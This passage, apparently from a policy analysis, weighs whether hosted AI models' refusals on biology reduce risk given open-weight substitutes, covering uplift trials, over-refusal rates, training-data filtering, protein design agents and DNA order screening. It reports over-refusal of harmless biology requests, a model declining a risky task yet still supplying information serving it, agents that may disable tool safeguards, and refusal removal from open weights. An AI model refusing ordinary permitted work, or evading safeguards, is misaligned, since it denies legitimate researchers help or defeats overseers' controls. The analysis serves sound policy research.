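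Anthropic found more help for experts in two trials of later models than OpenAI had found in 2024. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, PhD-level participants with the model did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In the Mythos Preview trial, which involved 33 PhD-level biologists and a catastrophic scenario, participants with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those without. Anthropic's reviewers judged that even the best plans would not have fully worked. The two trials used different tasks, so their results don't show a trend.

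Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study not yet published. Because the model gave only general direction on risky subjects, they thought it would be of limited use to beginners. An experienced person might still benefit from learning which obstacles matter most and which direction to try.

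This distinction counts against refusals that withhold practical details but allow strategic advice. Such refusals withhold details that beginners need but often can't use, and they allow the strategic advice that an expert, who can supply the details, may want.

Anthropic has become less sure that it can rule out such help. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. If it also matched it in biology, which CAISI did not test in the same way, an open-weight model with the same unresolved risk has been available since then, and a state programme could easily run it.

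### What hosted services withhold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists real-time monitoring, controls on who can use the models and tighter security among the measures. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). But a refusal rate depends on the requests tested, and open requests for weapons are the easiest to recognise.

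CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and four American hosted models, which had all their public safeguards on, a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than any of the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded willingness and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct. It tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place, so a copy with its refusals removed would answer more.

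A model can refuse a request and still give useful information. In one of SecureBio's agent tasks, GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the time, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer when it did. In other cases it declined a risky task, offered a harmless alternative, and then gave information that would have served the original purpose. The filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test might have caught some of these answers.

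Refusals also affect people with harmless requests. The software company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three requests, with each set covering one task at three levels of biological risk, and tested them on 19 models. *Five Things* reports that refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless requests, up from 33% for the previous version, but did not refuse more of the risky ones. Applied Scientific Intelligence sells AI tools for biology and has an interest in permissive models, but it published its prompts and data for others to check.

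The models that refused most were often the worst at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals in the test carried the same policy code, which suggests that the requests were blocked by a filter rather than by the model itself. A filter that distinguishes poorly between the two can block more dangerous requests only by also blocking many ordinary biology requests.

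Scientists have responded to refusals by switching to open-weight models. bede.im reports that hosted models often refuse mundane questions, while unmodified open-weight models consistently answer them. Comparing six models cost $4.59 through OpenRouter and required no hardware purchase or modified copy. These users had done nothing wrong, so their behaviour doesn't measure how many attackers would switch, but it shows that a trained biologist can switch in minutes. Among the people most able to misuse biological help, s is probably close to 1, and the value of a refusal depends almost entirely on the closed advantage.

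Routing sensitive requests to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 does, is less restrictive than refusing them. Legitimate biologists get a slightly worse answer instead of none. If the weaker model is about as good as the best open-weight one, an attacker gains nothing by switching to an open model, and the developer keeps a record of the conversation. This works only while the weaker model is no better than the open models anyone can download, so the developer has to keep measuring those models to choose the fallback.

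Vetted access gives approved organisations the strongest help while withholding it from the public. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to approved organisations that work on defences against disease. The first group included SecureBio, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines. As with Mythos in hacking, the arrangement does little for a capable scientist who hasn't been approved.

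### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Classifiers, routing and vetting don't carry over to downloaded copies of a model, but an open-weight developer can try to preserve the capability gap between open-weight and hosted models by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data.

Removing knowledge after training works much less well than filtering the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse the removal. Like Casper and colleagues, they think filtering is more robust against complex harms such as weapon development. Such projects need many specialised facts that are rare in ordinary writing.

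OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that filtering training data may limit a model's biological ability less than hoped. OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and cut several biological datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that was trained on the full biological datasets. The two models did about equally well on biology.

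Halving a dataset is a mild form of filtering, since a fact that appears in twenty papers still appears in about ten. The result is therefore weak evidence about stricter filtering. Wallace and colleagues found it reassuring in one respect. If less biological data did not make the model worse, adding more of the same may not quickly make it better, which would hinder an attacker trying to improve gpt-oss that way.

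Even if a strict filter removes a published fact from a model's training data, a model with a web browser can look it up and reason about it. OpenAI trained its worst-case version of gpt-oss to browse because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. Filtering is therefore likely to be more effective against tacit knowledge and obscure details that are hard to find by searching than against published facts.

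The training data is also far too large for people to read, so a filter has to identify the hazardous material automatically. Much of the knowledge needed to grow a dangerous virus also helps in making vaccines, so thorough filtering produces a model that is worse at medicine. A developer that sells its model to drug companies therefore has a reason to filter lightly. The loss is easier to accept for a general assistant or a programming model, whose users would rarely notice it.

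Data filtering and refusals reinforce each other. If all the leading open developers filtered hazardous biology out of their training data, H_o would fall, and each refusal by a hosted model would avert more harm than it does now.

### Does a substitute already exist?

Several developers of open-weight models argue that their models add little to the harmful capability already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open models and doesn't go beyond publicly available science. It concludes that Beam would not increase the scale or sophistication of harmful activity, and also cites practical barriers outside the model. OpenAI had made a similar argument about gpt-oss and biology. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, comparing the model's usefulness for weapons with the results of a shallow web search. Its tests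 ran over several conversations and included copies of the model with the refusals removed.

The reasoning is sound for published facts and summaries of research. It is weaker for other kinds of help, because a model can know as much as its rivals and still be worse at troubleshooting a failed experiment. A new open model's similarity to older open ones also doesn't show how far it is from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that gap determines what help users lose when a hosted model refuses.

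People who stress the last step of expertise argue that a long project fails at its hardest point, so help that is nearly good enough is of little use. To illustrate when they would be right, suppose the best open model's help rates 50 on some scale and the best hosted model's rates 60, both invented scores.

| Help the project needs | Open model (50) | Hosted model (60) | What a refusal withholds from someone who switches |
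|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Enough | Enough | Nothing |
| 55 | Too little | Enough | The missing step |
| 80 | Too little | Too little | Nothing decisive |

A ten-point gap matters a great deal in the middle row and hardly at all in the others. As both kinds of model improve, a project that needs a score of 80 today will enter the middle row when hosted models reach 80 and leave it when open-weight models do. Refusals by hosted models then delay the project by some months. That delay is less useful in biology than in software, because developing a vaccine takes longer than writing a software patch. Real projects don't have such a sharp threshold, since skill, money and luck can make up for weaker advice.

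The laboratory trial suggests that neither open nor hosted models in 2025 could give beginners enough of the practical skill they lacked. Nobody has run a similar trial with trained scientists. Anthropic's written trials suggest that hosted models now give trained scientists real help with planning, and the open models of late 2026 are probably as good as the hosted models used in the earlier of those trials. Any decisive advantage for hosted models would have to come from abilities that have improved since then, most likely troubleshooting and long agentic work.

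The uncertainty is a reason to keep refusing, because a mistaken answer could in the worst case contribute to an epidemic, while a researcher who is refused unnecessarily loses some time and spends a few cents on OpenRouter. But this argument applies only to sustained practical help with dangerous pathogens, and to strategic advice that would get an expert past an obstacle. Hosted services refused far more requests than that in 2026. The argument doesn't justify refusing a question about preparing patient samples, which DeepSeek V4-Pro answers well for five cents.

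## Biological design software

Chatbots can advise on experiments, but biologists usually design new proteins and genes with specialised software. The best of this software has often been free to download, and chatbots have been worse at design. A hosted chatbot's refusal therefore does little to stop someone from designing a harmful protein or gene. Refusals may come to matter more, because hosted models have begun to design proteins and to run the open tools for people who lack the skill to use them.

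### How design models differ from chatbots

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Protein models learn from databases of known chains and shapes, and genome models learn from DNA, much as chatbots learn from text. A protein design model takes a target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, and proposes a new protein that might attach to it. Most protein and genome models can't hold a conversation or explain why an experiment failed.

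Designing such a protein, called a binder, usually takes several programs. One generates a shape that would fit the target. Another chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts how the chain would actually fold, so that the designer can discard poor candidates. A laboratory then makes the remaining ones and tests whether they bind. Bengio and colleagues note that AI designs often fail these tests, but that testing them is still much faster than designing proteins by hand. They also describe the first AI design of a whole genome, in which a genome model generated from scratch a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

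According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, most of these models are small, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and even the largest training runs took about a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a leading chatbot. Universities can therefore afford to build leading models, and they produce most of the published ones. Good data seem to limit progress more than computing power does.

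Academics also tend to give their tools away. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design model about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that specialized tools still outperform large general biology models on specific tasks. For this step, H_o was probably higher than H_c, so someone ChatGPT refused could switch to better software.

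Some leading design tools are closed. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses its latest models only internally. Teran expects private data to widen the gap between such tools and open ones. But the public can't use these closed models, so they don't make a chatbot's refusal more valuable.

### Few tools have safeguards

RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the highest-risk tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13. The rating considers how easily people can get a tool as well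 as what it can do, so open tools were more likely to be rated Red.

A larger survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 models released since September 2024. That figure overstates how common safeguards are among design tools, because Epoch AI's database includes leading chatbots, 95% of which had safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models, or about 17, had them.

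Epoch AI may have missed a few safeguards, because it used a language model to read most of the papers and checked by hand only the entries that reported one. Many of the models also have no obvious need for safeguards, since a program that predicts how a drug molecule behaves would be of little use as a weapon. The eight open tools in RAND's top group are more worrying than the low overall rate of safeguards.

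The surveys disagree about how open the field is. Bengio and colleagues write that most biological AI tools are open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of its models. Its database includes hundreds of obscure academic models, which may explain part of the difference. Withholding weights protects less for these tools than for a chatbot, because almost half of the models come with their training data and many are small enough for another university group to train again.

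### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Anyone can download Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter genome model from the Arc Institute. Its developers left the DNA of certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, did the same with the version they published. These safeguards have not proved durable, because further training can restore the missing ability once the weights are public.

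### GPT-6 designs proteins

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding for all five targets.

In the first test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders. Specialised models then supplied the amino acids and selected which candidates to make. The laboratory tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, the open tool that RFdiffusion3 has since replaced, reported 19%.

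In the second test, GPT-6.2 took six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and rewrote the sequences of the parts that touch the target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 bound. This is a much higher rate, but the model started from proteins that already worked.

GPT-6.2 was therefore no better than free software at inventing binders, and it needed specialised models to finish the task. An unreleased OpenAI model provides a stronger sign of change. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of its designs met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI states that the internal model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks", as quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). The MotifBench designs existed only on a computer, and designs that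 look good there can still fail in a laboratory.

If OpenAI releases a model like this, hosted chatbots could for the first time have an advantage over open-weight tools in biological design, and their refusals would start to keep that capability from users. The advantage might not last, because OpenAI attributes the ability to general knowledge, reasoning and code, and open-weight language models have so far caught up in those areas within months.

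### A hosted assistant that runs the open tools

Hosted models may already have an advantage in operating design software. The software is free, but using it well takes expertise. The user has to choose among dozens of programs, install the ones they need, prepare the inputs and judge the results. An AI agent can do much of this.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked on 16 targets for 24 to 48 hours at a time. The models researched each target, chose where a protein should attach, installed open-source design tools and submitted 30 ranked designs per target. Nobody intervened in the scientific decisions. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, and one target gave no usable results. Across the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, with at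 least one success on 14 targets.

| Who designed the binders | Designs tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised models for sequences and selection | 322 | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | – | 19% |
| Claude, running open tools | 1,320 | 26.8% |

The table is only a rough comparison because the targets differed, and some are much harder than others. None of Claude's designs succeeded on one target, and 80% succeeded on another. On a target from a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, while 9 of 245 comparable entries did.

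The trial does not show that a beginner could have got these results. Claude worked from about 16,000 words of expert instructions, although Anthropic has published them, so the next user doesn't have to write them. A campaign against a single target also had a computing budget of $10,000. Shanehsazzadeh didn't have human experts do the same work for comparison. The trial had nothing to do with weapons, and a protein that binds to its target is far from being one.

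Shanehsazzadeh writes that such work is within reach of any laboratory because every design model Claude used is open-source. But Claude itself is hosted and can refuse. A refusal delays an expert who can run the tools unaided, but it may put the whole design process out of reach for someone who can't, even though every tool in it is free. Hosted models therefore probably had an advantage over open-weight models for non-experts in mid-2026.

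Hosted models' advantage is unlikely to be large or to last long. When each model worked on many targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's, a difference that could be chance. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 36.7% on the same targets when it had a separate session and 2.8 times the computing budget for each one. Money and time seem to have mattered more than having the strongest model. The open-weight GLM-5.3 already beats Opus 4.8 at building exploits, another long technical task, so an open-weight agent may be able to do this work too, though the trial didn't include one.

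Newer hosted models may have moved ahead again. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at running protein design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. Restricting access to a tool is less useful when an agent can rebuild it from its published description.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the same concern. The Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers of hosted models, distinguishes between agents that let more people use existing tools and agents that let experts build something more dangerous than they otherwise could. Refusals by hosted models reduce the first danger more, since experts can run the software in other ways. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a design tool won't be enough, because an agent may ignore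 or disable them. It wants developers to monitor which tools an agent calls and what code it runs, which only a hosted service can do.

### Managed access to the tools

Developers can take a middle course between publishing a design tool and keeping it secret. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes managed access, in which people get more of a tool's abilities once they show a legitimate reason to use it. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* lists three parts of the scheme: rating each tool's risk, setting tiers of access and verifying users' identities. NTI's *Risky Business* describes another safeguard, a method for screening what users enter into a protein design tool.

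Several companies already sell protein design through a website or programming interface without releasing the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for the latest version of its life sciences model, lists trust-based access among the safeguards.

Managed access can't recall the eight open tools in RAND's top group, so it is mainly useful for tools that don't exist yet. It can also fail. Teran mentions reports that people got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission within days of its announcement. A university group that wants other scientists to use and cite its model also has little reason to check users' identities unless its funders or journals require it.

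### Checking orders for DNA

A design on a computer must be turned into something physical before it can infect anyone, and to do that, most people order DNA from a company that makes it to specification. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening lowers both H_c and H_o because it works the same way whether the customer used ChatGPT, a private open-weight model or no AI at all.

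In the United States this screening is voluntary. On 4 February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. In June an open letter also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Without a legal requirement, a company that screens carefully loses time and may lose customers to one that doesn't, and someone with bad intentions can look for a company that screens poorly or not at all. An American law would not solve this problem among suppliers abroad.

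Design software also worsens a technical weakness in screening, which usually looks for similarity to known threats. A design model can propose a sequence that has the same function as a known threat but looks different. According to Teran, critics of the bill therefore want screening that predicts what a sequence does. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) addressed this weakness, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening can now detect some sequences that AI has reworked.

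Similarity screening should still stop a beginner who tries to order a known pathogen, even if an open-weight model answered all of their questions. It is less reliable against an expert with good design software, and a chatbot's refusal would hardly slow that expert down either. The remaining obstacles for the expert are the identity check and the laboratory work.
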